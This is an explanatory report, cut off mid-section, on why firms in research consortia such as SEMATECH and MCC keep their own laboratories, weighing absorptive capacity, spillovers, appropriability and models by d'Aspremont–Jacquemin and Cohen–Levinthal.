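# Absorptive capacity and why firms in research consortia keep in-house R and D

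## Background: research spending, spillovers and consortia

A research consortium is a group of firms that fund or carry out research together and share the results. Firms that join one usually keep their own laboratories, even when the consortium shares every finding with all its members. Economists have offered several explanations. The best known is absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. If that ability comes from doing research, a firm that closed its laboratory would be much less able to use other firms' research. Other economists think this explains less than it seems to, or that the laboratories need no special explanation. The answer matters to governments that subsidise joint research, because the saving they hope for depends on how much research the members can stop doing themselves.

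### Why firms pay for research

The standard definition of research and development (R&D) comes from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for statisticians. R&D is creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge and to find new applications for it. Basic research seeks knowledge with no particular use in view, applied research seeks it for a practical aim, and experimental development uses it to make or improve products and processes. To qualify as R&D, the work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The novelty requirement excludes work that a firm does to copy, imitate or reverse engineer, because the knowledge it yields is not new. A firm could therefore spend a good deal on learning from its rivals and report little of it as R&D.

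Businesses performed an estimated 77% of American R&D in 2024 and funded 75% of it, according to NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering. About two thirds of the national total was experimental development. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that $635 billion of the $722 billion for 2023 came from companies' own funds. SSTI's *Useful Stats*, which draws on the same survey, gives a business total of $765 billion for 2024.

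Firms spend money on research because they expect to earn it back. A new product brings in sales, and a new process makes an old product cheaper to produce. Most economic models in this field include only the second effect. In these models, research lowers a firm's cost per unit, and the firm earns more for as long as its costs stay below its rivals' costs.

### Spillovers and appropriability

A spillover is knowledge produced by one firm that others can use without paying for it. A competitor might take a product apart, hire away an engineer, or see from a product on sale that it can be made. Because one firm's use of a finding does not stop another from using it, economists since Nelson and Arrow have treated knowledge as close to a public good. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel (2015) describe the traditional view that a firm does less research when it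 cannot capture the full return, which is a common argument for tax credits. They contrast this with Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's 1989 reply that if research also teaches a firm how to learn from others, spillovers give it a reason to do more.

Appropriability is the degree to which a firm keeps the profit from its own findings. The familiar way to protect that profit is a patent, which lets the holder exclude others from using an invention for a time in return for publishing it. Secrecy avoids publication, but it fails once somebody else works out the invention. A firm can also use lead time, selling first and trying to have the next version ready by the time imitators arrive. Firms also rely on factories, sales forces and service networks that an imitator would have to match.

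For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed managers at 1,478 laboratories of US manufacturing firms in 1994, asking what share of their innovations each means of protection had been effective for. Secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50% for new products, and patents scored lowest among the major means. For new production processes, which outsiders seldom see, secrecy scored clearly highest. Makers of drugs and medical equipment found patents effective for more than half of their new products, but even in those industries some other means scored higher.

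The managers chose not to patent some inventions because rivals could legally invent around a patent and could learn too much from the application. One chemical executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the survey counts innovations without measuring their value, so a firm whose patents protect only a tenth of its inventions might still make most of its money from that tenth.

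Patents appear less important in newer survey data. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015 and found that about 95% of firms call utility patents, the ordinary kind for inventions, unimportant. This figure does not represent the view of firms that do research, because the sample covers businesses of every sort and most of them invent little.

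Fewer than 2% of firms hold patents, but those firms do over 90% of private R&D in the United States. Firms again rank trade secrets above patents.

A firm that relies on secrecy and lead time loses both advantages over the other members of a consortium for any findings they pool.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge written down in a form others can read, such as a formula, a blueprint or a paper. Tacit knowledge stays in the heads and habits of the people who have it. The OECD says the results of R&D must not remain tacit, because they could be lost. It expects a business to record them for its own researchers, even if it keeps them secret from everyone else. In one of its examples, mechanics working on passenger aircraft learn things that the maintenance manual lacks, and a project that collects and properly writes up those lessons can count as R&D.

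Codification makes knowledge easier to transfer, to rivals as well as to colleagues. *Secrecy and Patents*, a study of American trade-secret law, gives the example of the periodic table, which weakened secrecy by making chemical products easier to reverse engineer but also helped chemists describe their inventions in patents. Writing knowledge down therefore does not always make it harder to profit from.

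A research consortium can send a report to all its members at once, but it can pass on what its engineers know and have not written down only when people travel between the consortium and its member firms.

### What a research consortium does

The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* defines a research "joint venture" broadly, as any group of activities by two or more parties for purposes such as experiment, systematic study, or the development and testing of basic engineering techniques. Economists also use the term "research joint venture" in their models for what this report calls a consortium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*, partners in joint projects can share costs, risks, facilities and expertise. Opponents fear that such projects reduce the competition on which innovation depends.

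Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Firms may coordinate their spending, so that each decides how much research to fund by considering the benefit to the others as well as to itself. They may also share results to avoid duplicating research. A consortium can do either or both, and in the standard models its members still compete for customers.

Some firms may join research joint ventures for reasons other than the research. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky and Helland report that thousands of firms take part in these ventures each year, many of them alongside rivals. They studied a policy change that affected the gains from collusion but not those from joint research, and estimated that it reduced the probability of joining by 30% on average. Membership alone is therefore weak evidence that a firm wants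 the findings.

The best-known American consortium is SEMATECH, which 14 US semiconductor makers founded in 1987 to improve how they made chips. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that the Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The consortium did not design or sell chips.

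Member firms also lent the consortium about 220 of its roughly 400 technical staff, for stays of 6 to 30 months. Several executives told the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, that the technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction". This would be expected if much of the technology was tacit, but the only evidence is the testimony of a few managers, and nobody measured how the technology spread.

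The by-laws also dealt with appropriability. At first, equipment makers who developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. The consortium suspended that rule in late 1991, but members, who had given up lead time over one another, could still get new equipment six to nine months before outsiders.

### The puzzle

If five firms each spend 10 on the same problem, the industry spends 50 and finds the same answer five times. A pool could solve the problem once for 10, with 2 from each firm, and give all five the result, saving 40. Flamm and Wang give the general rule that if pooled research is a perfect substitute for a firm's own, every dollar a pool of N members spends replaces N dollars of spending in their own laboratories, for a net saving of N − 1 dollars.

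The saving shrinks if the members keep working on the problem themselves. If each firm still spends 4 in its own laboratory, the total is 30, made up of 10 for the pool and 20 for the firms' laboratories, and the saving falls from 40 to 20. If each spends 8, the total is back at 50 and there is no saving.

Yet members of real consortia do keep their laboratories. Before SEMATECH, its members spent about 10% of sales on R&D, and Irwin and Klenow report that they continued to do most of their research independently. This is puzzling in their model. If 14 equal members each contribute 1% of sales and the government matches every dollar, the consortium does research worth 28% of one member's sales, and every member receives all of it. If a dollar of that research were as useful as a dollar of the member's own, each member would receive research worth nearly three times what its laboratory cost.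 Even if the shared research were worth only 36 cents on the dollar, a member could have closed its laboratory without losing out, because 0.36 times 28 is about 10. So either the shared research was worth well under 36 cents on the dollar to members, or it could not replace their own research.

The 36-cent figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal members, so it is not very reliable. For a firm with $2 billion of chip sales, SEMATECH's entire $200 million budget came to 10% of sales, about the cost of a typical member's own research. Such a firm could have closed its laboratory only if each dollar of shared research had been worth a full dollar of its own, though it could still have cut a great deal of its research at a lower value.

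It is unclear whether SEMATECH's members cut their R&D spending. Irwin and Klenow estimated that the consortium lowered members' combined R&D spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 1.4% of sales. Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Even if the original estimate is right, members in the sample still spent 10.6% of sales on R&D in 1991.

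These totals cover whole companies, including chip design, which SEMATECH did not work on. Flamm and Wang describe members who jointly funded common projects while competing on others that they ran internally and guarded against leaks. Some of the apparent puzzle therefore arises because firms' in-house work addressed different problems from the consortium's. The totals do not show how much members kept spending of their own on the problems they had pooled.

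### Notation

Three symbols recur in the models, and all of them follow Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*.

- x is a firm's in-house research: the R&D it does with its own staff and money.
- β is the spillover, the share of rivals' research that leaks out. It runs from 0 to 1. At β = 0.5, a unit of rivals' research that the firm is able to use lowers its costs half as much as a unit of its own.
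- δ is the difficulty of absorption, or how much in-house research a firm needs to make use of a given piece of outside knowledge. It runs from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible).

In the five-firm example, each firm's four rivals spend 40 between them, and β is 0.5. If δ is 0, the firm can use all 40, which are worth 20 units of its own research. If δ is 1, it can use none of the 40, whatever β is. If δ is between 0 and 1, the firm can use more of the 40 as its own research, x, increases. The effective spillover is the value of a unit of rivals' research relative to a unit of the firm's own, after counting the cost of absorbing it. It equals β when absorption is effortless and is lower otherwise.

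Flamm and Wang explain that β is 1 in the simplest model of a joint venture, because every member receives everything. A sharing agreement does not determine δ, because a member may have all of the consortium's reports and still need to do work before it can use them.

### The answers on offer

Economists and management scholars have given five main explanations for why firms in research consortia keep in-house R and D. These explanations overlap, and more than one may apply to the same laboratory.

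- Shared research does replace in-house research where it can, and the laboratories that remain are working on something else.
- A firm needs in-house research in order to learn, so x pays for access to other people's findings as well as for its own.
- Firms choose how much to learn from their rivals, for instance by steering their research towards or away from what the rivals are doing, which makes δ partly a decision.
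- Learning depends on the partner, and a firm that easily absorbs one ally's work may get little from another's.
- The laboratories exist for other reasons, such as products that only one firm makes or findings it wants to keep secret, and any help they give with learning is a by-product.

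## The view that shared research can replace a firm's own

On this view, a finding is as useful to a firm that receives it as to the firm that made it, so consortium members gain nothing by also working on the shared problem in their own laboratories.

### Costly to find, cheap to reuse

The argument began with two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Richard Nelson published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow put the case in more general terms in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

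Any number of firms can use a finding once it exists, and Arrow observed that passing it on often costs very little. If it cost nothing, the efficient price would be zero, because any higher price would deter somebody who could use the finding. But at that price nobody earns back the cost of the research. Patents and secrecy let a firm profit from a finding only by keeping other firms from using it.

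Arrow therefore expected private firms to do too little research, especially basic research, which is used mainly in other research. Governments and other non-profit bodies would have to pay for more of it. Arrow wrote that "there is really no need for the firm to be the fundamental unit" of organisation in invention. The alternatives he suggested were contracts with individual researchers and institutes financed by industries, governments and philanthropists. The industry-financed institutes would be very similar to research consortia.

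Nelson (2006) recalls in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* that in his earlier paper he also favoured doing basic research in universities and public laboratories, because they were more used than business laboratories to making their findings public.

A consortium also avoids a problem Arrow identified in selling information. A buyer cannot tell what a finding is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. Consortium members pay for research before it is done and receive whatever it produces, so nobody has to price an undisclosed finding. They still have to guess whether the programme as a whole will be worth the subscription.

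The saving from pooling depends on what the separate laboratories would have done. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment adds little, but one that tries another approach may succeed where the first fails. Arrow thought a new line of research should start with a wide variety of studies and drop the weaker ones as results came in. Each decision to drop a study should draw on everything learned so far, but competing firms do not share everything they learn.

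Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024) model this choice between approaches in *Research Joint Ventures*. Suppose, for example, that ten approaches cost the same and look equally promising, that only one will work, and that each of two firms can afford to try three. If both pick the same three, they pay for six trials and have a 30% chance of success. Together they could try five different approaches, which would cost less and raise the chance to 50%.

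The effect of a joint venture on innovation depends partly on how hard the firms compete, because a firm that shares an innovation with its rival gives up the lead it would have gained by innovating alone. Brunner and colleagues find that a joint venture makes success more likely when competition is mild. When competition is strong and money is easy to borrow, the venture tries fewer approaches than the two firms would have tried separately. If borrowing is expensive enough, pooling can raise the chance of success even under strong competition, because the money the firms save on duplicate projects pays for new ones.

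### How spillovers weaken the incentive to do research

So far the case for pooling rests on avoiding waste. Michael Spence added an argument about incentives in a 1984 paper on cost reduction and competition. Leahy and Neary credit him with proposing research joint ventures as a remedy for the way spillovers weaken firms' incentive to do research, though he did not develop the idea fully.

The model that did so, and that most later work builds on, comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms make the same product. The price is a − bQ, where Q is their combined output, so it falls as they sell more. Firm 1's cost per unit is

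A − x₁ − βx₂.

Here A is the cost before any research, x₁ is the amount by which firm 1's own research lowers it, and βx₂ is the part of firm 2's research that spills over to firm 1. Firm 2's cost has the same form with the subscripts swapped. Research costs γx²/2, so it has diminishing returns, and a firm must pay four times as much to double its cost reduction.

The firms act in two stages. They choose how much research to do, and then, knowing both amounts, each chooses how much to produce. The model is solved backwards, starting with output. Firm 1 produces

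q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

The term in x₂ explains the main result. Each unit of firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost by β, and a firm's own cost affects its output twice as much as its rival's cost does. The same research lowers firm 2's cost by 1, which lets firm 2 take sales from firm 1. The net effect is 2β − 1, so firm 1 gains from firm 2's research if β is above one half and loses if it is below.

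Firms that choose their research together, while still competing on output, take into account this effect on each other, which a firm deciding alone ignores. They therefore do more research than separate firms when β is above one half, and less when it is below. The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case in which a is 200, A is 100, b is 1 and γ is 2.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly |
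|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 1.0 | 14.3 | 40.0 |

Firms that decide separately do less research as more of it leaks, which is Spence's problem, but firms that decide jointly do more. With complete spillovers, the partners in this example do nearly three times as much research as they would separately.

Above the threshold, consumers gain as well, because lower costs lead the firms to produce more. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered firms that collude on output, which do still more research because they keep more of the gain, but produce less than firms that do not cooperate at all. The model thus supports joint research among firms that still compete for customers, but only when spillovers are large. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers: Erratum*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected an inverted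 inequality in the original article and concluded that when β is 0.4 or less, firms that do not cooperate come closest to the social optimum in both research and output.

### What the receiver has to do

Both firms keep doing their own research in this model. They agree on how much each will do, and at high β each does more than before. The idea that shared research can replace a firm's own comes from the cost formula. When β is 1, firm 1's cost is A − x₁ − x₂, so a given amount of research lowers that cost equally whichever firm does it.

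Firm 1 also benefits equally from its rival's research whether or not it does any of its own. If β is 0.8 and the rival's research is worth 30, that research lowers firm 1's unit cost by 24, whether firm 1 employs a thousand researchers or none. This is the case where δ is zero in Leahy and Neary's notation.

Copying may still cost something. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin mention, as one interpretation, that a firm can imitate a rival's invention for less than it would cost to invent the process itself, so a β below 1 could include the cost of imitation. But the discount is the same for every receiver, regardless of how much research it does itself.

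Their 1990 correction makes the assumption easier to see. It says that a β of 1 within a cooperating group means "perfect communication and utilization of the resulting information", and gives integrated laboratories as the example. A single number thus covers both sending the findings and being able to use them. The example also fits poorly with the hope of closing the members' laboratories, since somebody from each firm would presumably work in the integrated one.

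Leahy and Neary trace the belief that information is almost "costless to acquire" to Nelson and Arrow. Arrow wrote, more carefully, that information should be free apart from the cost of transmitting it, and that some of what a business learns in its daily work is available to others "only with special effort". Cohen and Levinthal replied in 1989 that this effort might be smaller for a firm that does research, which Arrow had not proposed.

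### The division of innovative labour

The view can hold even if learning has some cost, provided the cost is low or falling. Arora and Gambardella (1994), in *The changing technology of technological change*, give a reason to expect it to fall. They argue that most innovation used to come from trial and error, and that the results taught little that applied elsewhere. A dye maker who found that a batch came out better at a certain temperature had learned something about that particular dye and vat. Advances in science, computing and instruments now encourage firms to look also for the principle behind a result, which someone working with a different dye and vat can use.

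Such general knowledge is also easier to write down in terms outsiders understand. Arora and Gambardella conclude that some firms can specialise in producing new knowledge while others put it to use, an arrangement they call the division of innovative labour. It resembles the ordinary division of labour, in which a carmaker buys tyres from a specialist tyre maker. If a drug company can buy a promising molecule in the same way, it has less need to discover one itself. It can pay another firm to do research (contract research) or license an existing finding. Economists call this kind of trade a market for technology.

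Such a market has to overcome Arrow's problem of selling a secret. Patents help, because the seller can reveal an invention and still control its use. Payments that depend on results also help, because a buyer who pays royalties only on a successful product has less need to judge the finding in advance.

Medical biotechnology, the subject of *The Division of Innovative Labor in Biotechnology* (Arora and Gambardella, 1995), fits the description best. Until the 1980s, most new drugs came from the laboratories of large companies. Genetic engineering began in universities, and within about a decade over a thousand small research firms had formed to exploit it. Most could not afford long clinical trials and had no sales force, so they sold research or half-finished products to large companies that had the money and the sales staff. Genetically engineered human insulin followed this pattern. The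 work began with a DNA sequence synthesised at the City of Hope Medical Center, and a joint venture between Genentech, a small research firm, and Eli Lilly, a large drug company, developed the product and brought it to market.

General knowledge was not enough to produce this arrangement. In a 1991 directory of companies working on human diagnostics and therapies, 222 of the 287 American firms had fewer than 300 employees, compared with 5 of the 51 Japanese firms. The science was the same in both countries, and Arora and Gambardella attribute the American pattern to venture capital, close ties between universities and business, federal research money and strong patent protection, including a 1980 Supreme Court decision that allowed patents on living organisms.

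Many of the large companies kept doing basic and applied research in-house, and those with more expertise could better judge what a small firm would contribute before they bought it. In a sample of 81 large chemical and drug companies between 1983 and 1989, those with many outside links of one type, such as university agreements, tended to have many links of other types, such as shares in small firms. Some companies evidently sought much more outside knowledge than others, but the comparison does not show whether those companies did less research of their own as a result.

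Outside biotechnology, the view should fit best where users get the benefit of research by buying a product. A farmer can plant hybrid corn without knowing how to breed it, and a chip maker can buy a better machine without having designed one. In their 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin similarly expected larger spillovers for standardised goods, because research results are easier to build into them.

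The view fits less well where practice is ahead of theory. According to Nelson, engineers know that much of what they design works without knowing quite why, and medical scientists cannot fully explain how some effective drugs act. Even a strong science leaves people disagreeing about which path to take. Incomplete understanding weakens the argument from specialisation, because there may be no general principle to sell, and makes it riskier for an industry to put all its research in one place.

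### What the view predicts

A member of a well-run consortium should cut its own research on the shared subject. In the earlier five-firm example, each firm would spend only its share of the pool on the problem.

The prediction does not extend to the rest of a firm's research, which might even grow. Suppose a consortium in the invented case above solves a problem that neither firm was working on, and this lowers both firms' unit costs by 20 at no charge. The effect is the same as lowering A from 100 to 80. If β is 0.2 and the firms choose their remaining research separately, each now does 31.6 units of it instead of 26.3. Lower costs lead them to produce more, and a further cut in unit cost is worth more to a firm that makes more units. Their research increases even though absorbing the consortium's findings takes no effort.

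According to *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, earlier literature treated joint and separate research as substitutes. The paper models firms that do both at once and finds that the two reinforce each other. When two firms compete on output in the model, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total.

A member can keep or raise its research budget without this being evidence against the view that shared research can replace a firm's own. It would be evidence against the view if a member received all the consortium's results on a problem and still paid its own staff to repeat the research.

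## The view that a firm must do research to use research

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's staff often cannot use research results unless they have done similar work. If so, a consortium member has a good reason to repeat some of the shared research. A firm can have one part of absorptive capacity and lack another. For example, its engineers might recognise that a consortium's report on a new way of etching chips matters and assimilate its reasoning, but be unable to apply the method to their own production line.

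Cohen and Levinthal think a firm's absorptive capacity depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects, from basic skills and vocabulary to the latest results in a field. Firms pick up much of that knowledge as a by-product of their own R&D. Unlike d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, Cohen and Levinthal expect a firm to benefit more from its rivals' research the more research, x, it does itself. They had built that assumption into an economic model the year before.

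### How prior knowledge helps people learn

The argument begins with the psychology of memory. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so someone with more related concepts has more to link it to. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Those who knew Pascal had a better grasp of what the programming concepts meant.

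Harry Harlow, a psychologist who studied how practice on one problem helps with the next, concluded that little carries over if the learner stops before mastering the first kind of problem. An engineer who attends a two-day briefing at a consortium should therefore learn less than one who has worked on the same problem for a year.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that solving new problems and learning other people's solutions draw on much the same knowledge and mental processes, so practice at one should prepare people for the other. That would give a firm a reason to have its staff do research rather than only read about it. They also expect a person's expertise to change only gradually, because people learn best what is close to what they already know. A firm that cannot predict where the next useful finding will come from is therefore safer with staff of varied backgrounds.

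Later evidence supports the psychological premise less strongly than these examples suggest. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, pooled 8,776 estimates of how people's knowledge of a subject beforehand relates to what they know or learn afterwards. Those who knew more at the start also tended to know more at the end, with a correlation of 0.53. But that would be true even if nobody had learned anything. The correlation between prior knowledge and the amount learned was −0.06, which is close to zero. (The measure is the share of the possible improvement that a learner achieved, so going from 80% to 90% on a test counts the same as going from 0% to 50%.)

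Results varied so much that a new study could easily find a strong effect in either direction. Knowledge can hinder people, for instance when they keep looking for the features that mattered in past problems and miss a better solution. This counts against the idea that knowing more always makes further learning easier. It is much weaker evidence that a firm with no experts could follow a consortium's technical reports, because a teacher can adapt a lesson to what the class knows, but a consortium may not adapt its reports to its least expert member.

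### From the engineer to the firm

The person who understands an outside finding is often not the person who can use it. A physicist in the laboratory may see the value of a new technique that only the factory can apply, but the firm gains nothing if the factory's engineers cannot follow the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal therefore argue that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on more than the sum of its employees' individual capacities. It also depends on how well departments share knowledge and whether employees know which colleagues could help with a problem or use a discovery.

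Some firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow outside work and translate it into terms their colleagues understand. An engineer returning from a consortium could do this job. If a few such people were enough, a member firm could keep them and close the rest of its laboratory.

Cohen and Levinthal give two reasons to doubt that a firm can rely on a single gatekeeper to bring in outside research. First, when a field is changing quickly and nobody can predict which part of the firm will need a finding, the gatekeeper may not get it to the right place, so the firm does better to expose many of its people to outside work. Second, the gatekeeper's colleagues need enough background to understand what they are told, and they need more of it the more specialised they are.

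Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, studied gatekeepers among the 345 professionals at one American corporation's R&D facility. On one randomly chosen day a week for fifteen weeks, the staff reported whom they had talked to about work. Katz and Tushman defined gatekeepers as people in the top fifth both for conversations within their department and for conversations outside the company. Managers rated how well each project was doing.

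Development projects with a gatekeeper scored higher than those without (a correlation of 0.51), but research projects with a gatekeeper scored lower (−0.47). Technical service projects, which improve existing products, scored no differently with or without one. Katz and Tushman explain that scientists share methods and vocabulary with scientists elsewhere and can talk to them directly, whereas developers work on problems their company has defined in its own terms. Only 20 projects had gatekeepers, and managers may have put well-connected people on the development projects they thought most promising, so the correlations do not establish that gatekeepers caused the difference.

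Katz and Tushman also found that development and technical service projects with a gatekeeper performed better where the other members talked more to outsiders, even when the gatekeeper's own conversations were excluded. In the same kinds of project without a gatekeeper, more outside contact went with worse performance. They infer that gatekeepers teach their colleagues how to deal with outsiders as well as passing on news. Supervisors who were not gatekeepers did not have the same effect, so a manager who collects the reports would probably not be enough for a consortium member.

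### The cost of a shared language

People who work together develop a shorthand that helps them pass findings around the firm quickly, but it can also make outsiders harder to understand. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group whose members all know the same things may end up with "not invented here" syndrome, the habit of dismissing ideas because they came from somewhere else. They recommend that colleagues' knowledge overlap only in part, and point to Japanese firms that moved research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years.

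They cite work by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen as possible evidence. In the 1980 version, *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, Katz and Allen compared 50 project teams at an R&D facility. Teams performed best when their members averaged two to four years on the project. The ten teams averaging five years or more scored 4.07 on a seven-point scale, against 4.8 to 4.9 for teams averaging between one and a half and five years. Among teams averaging at least two and a half years, those with longer tenure had less contact with professionals outside the company.

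Longer-serving teams also talked less among themselves, which Katz and Allen had not expected. A private language should make it easier to talk to teammates, so it does not explain this well unless the shorthand meant they needed fewer conversations. Katz and Allen suggest that members had divided up the work and settled into routines. Whatever the cause, if a firm cut its laboratory down to a small, permanent team for following the consortium, that team would risk losing touch with outside work.

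### Lockout

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's past research has two effects on its later ability to learn. Absorptive capacity accumulates, because what a firm learns this year makes next year's findings easier to learn. It also shapes what the firm expects from a field, since people who know the field can judge what an early result implies about the field's prospects.

Together these effects can shut a firm out of a field. Suppose that keeping up with the field costs 2 a year, and that every year away adds 3 to the cost of catching up. A firm that thinks the field unpromising stops its research. Two years later, an early result suggests that the field will produce something worth 12 to the firm. Catching up would cost 6, so it would pay to return, but the firm no longer employs anyone who can see what the result means. After five years everyone, including the firm, can see that the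 field has succeeded, but catching up would now cost 15, which is more than the 12 it would gain, so the firm is right to stay out.

Cohen and Levinthal use the term "lockout" for the condition of a firm that lacks the knowledge to appreciate an outside idea, or would have to spend more than the idea is worth to acquire it. A firm may reach this condition through a series of decisions that each looked sensible at the time. They suggest that some apparent cases of "not invented here", the refusal to accept outside ideas, are really lockout. A firm that refuses an idea could understand and use it if its staff were willing, so new managers or team members might solve the problem.

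Real cases are harder to interpret. Cohen and Levinthal quote the political economist Robert Reich, who feared in 1987 that Monsanto could never return to a type of silicon manufacturing it had abandoned, but that was a prediction. They also mention calculator makers that left the industry when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. Those firms may have failed because they could not learn electronics, or because they lacked money or customers.

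Cohen and Levinthal later modelled the argument mathematically in *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (1994), first for a monopolist and then for an established firm facing a new entrant. In *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"* (1997), Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg praised the idea but questioned the relevance of the monopoly case, the model's treatment of competition as entry by another firm, and the way the firm revises its expectations. Cohen and Levinthal answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm'"* that the critics' way of revising expectations had the same qualitative properties as their own, and that the critics never showed how it would change the results. Even if the model is sound, it shows only that lockout can follow from reasonable decisions, not how often it happens.

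A consortium might protect its members from half of the problem. Its researchers could tell a member that a neglected field had become promising. If the member believed them, it would correct its expectations in time, but it would still have to pay to catch up.

### What this implies for consortia

Cohen and Levinthal warn people who promote joint research in fast-moving fields that the cost of joining a venture is only part of the cost of benefiting from it. Members must also be ready to invest in their own ability to use the results, and this spending reduces the saving from pooling, as in the earlier five-firm example.

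Cohen and Levinthal use the cost of using a venture's results to explain two observations by other scholars. Albert Link reported in 1987 that cooperative ventures were more typical of industries with mature technologies than of those with fast-moving ones. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reported in 1989 that ventures set up for basic or longer-term research came under growing pressure to pursue short-term goals. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that many ventures start in areas where members can use the results cheaply, or drift towards such areas.

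They offer this as only a partial explanation, and others also fit. Firms in a fast-moving field have more to lose by sharing findings, because being first is worth more there. The pattern Link found may also have changed. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes hundreds of agreements linking American firms' research by the 1990s. SEMATECH, a consortium in the fast-moving semiconductor industry, began in the year of Link's report.

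MCC, a consortium of American computer and electronics firms founded in 1982, shows the drift towards short-term work. According to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992), its charter stressed high-risk projects lasting six to ten years, but some members worried that it was not producing technology they could sell, and it later put more weight on short-term projects. This is weak support for Cohen and Levinthal's explanation, because members could want quicker returns even if absorbing the long-term results took no effort.

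MCC's staffing supports this view better. MCC hired many of its staff from outside, and the National Academies thought this appeared to hinder the transfer of its technology to members. Staff on loan from a member would have known that firm's needs and could have taken what they learned back with them. Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* reports that after 1990 MCC concentrated on creating spin-off companies, then decided that this had drawn attention away from the underlying research and put collaborative research first again.

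### How much knowledge, and from where?

Cohen and Levinthal make a good case that a firm needs some prior knowledge to learn from others. It is harder to say how much it needs, and therefore how large a laboratory absorptive capacity can explain. If every extra researcher helps a firm absorb more, then every cut reduces its access to outside findings. But there may be a threshold beyond which more researchers don't help. If 10 engineers are enough to follow a consortium's work, a firm with 500 could lose 490 and learn just as much from the consortium, so it must be keeping most of them for some other reason.

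In a difficult field, a firm might have to do a lot of research before it can use research from outside. Cohen and Levinthal expect firms to need more research of their own where knowledge is complex, builds heavily on earlier findings or advances quickly. They do not estimate how much, and they concede that they have little confidence that firms choose the right amount, because the benefits are indirect. Even for individual learners, Simonsmeier and colleagues call for more experiments to find out what level of prior knowledge is useful.

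Firms can also gain the knowledge without doing research. Cohen and Levinthal say that manufacturing experience helps a firm recognise and adopt better ways to organise or automate production, and that firms can invest directly in this ability by sending staff for advanced technical training. They cite studies in which firms with their own R&D made better use of outside information, but those firms may also have had better engineers or managers. SEMATECH worked on how to make chips, so its members may have learned in their own factories much of what they needed to use its results. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can buy this ability ready-made, partly because it includes knowing the firm's own products and routines. People learn those by working at the firm, in or outside its laboratory.

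Another difficulty is that if absorptive capacity is a by-product of research, it may not be the reason firms do that research. Cohen and Levinthal expect it to come from routine work when the outside knowledge is close to what the firm already does, and to require deliberate spending when it is not. If a firm would run a laboratory anyway for its own products, it gains the ability to learn at no extra cost, and the wish to learn from a consortium is not why it keeps the laboratory open. That wish would explain in-house research only if firms did more research than their own products justify, and did most of it where outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb.

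## Cohen and Levinthal's model of research spending and their test

If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where there is a lot to learn and learning is hard. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, modeled this idea and tested it on the research spending of American manufacturers. The model shows when spillovers encourage research instead of discouraging it.

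### How much a firm can use

In the common notation, a firm's usable knowledge is

z = x + γ(x, δ)(βX + K).

Here x is the firm's own research, X is the total research of its rivals, and β is the share of X that leaks out. K is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the findings of university and government laboratories. The new element is γ, the fraction of this outside knowledge that the firm can absorb. It is unrelated to the γ that set the cost of research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. The fraction rises with the firm's own research, though each further unit adds less, and it falls as learning gets more difficult.

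A consortium can increase β by making members share their findings, or K by running its own laboratory. In both cases, a member absorbs only the fraction γ of what the consortium sends it.

As an invented illustration, let γ be x/(x + 10), and suppose there are 100 units of knowledge outside the firm.

| Own research x | Fraction absorbed | Usable knowledge z | Knowledge added by a little more research, per unit |
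|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 17% | 19 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 50% | 60 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 75% | 105 | 1.6 |

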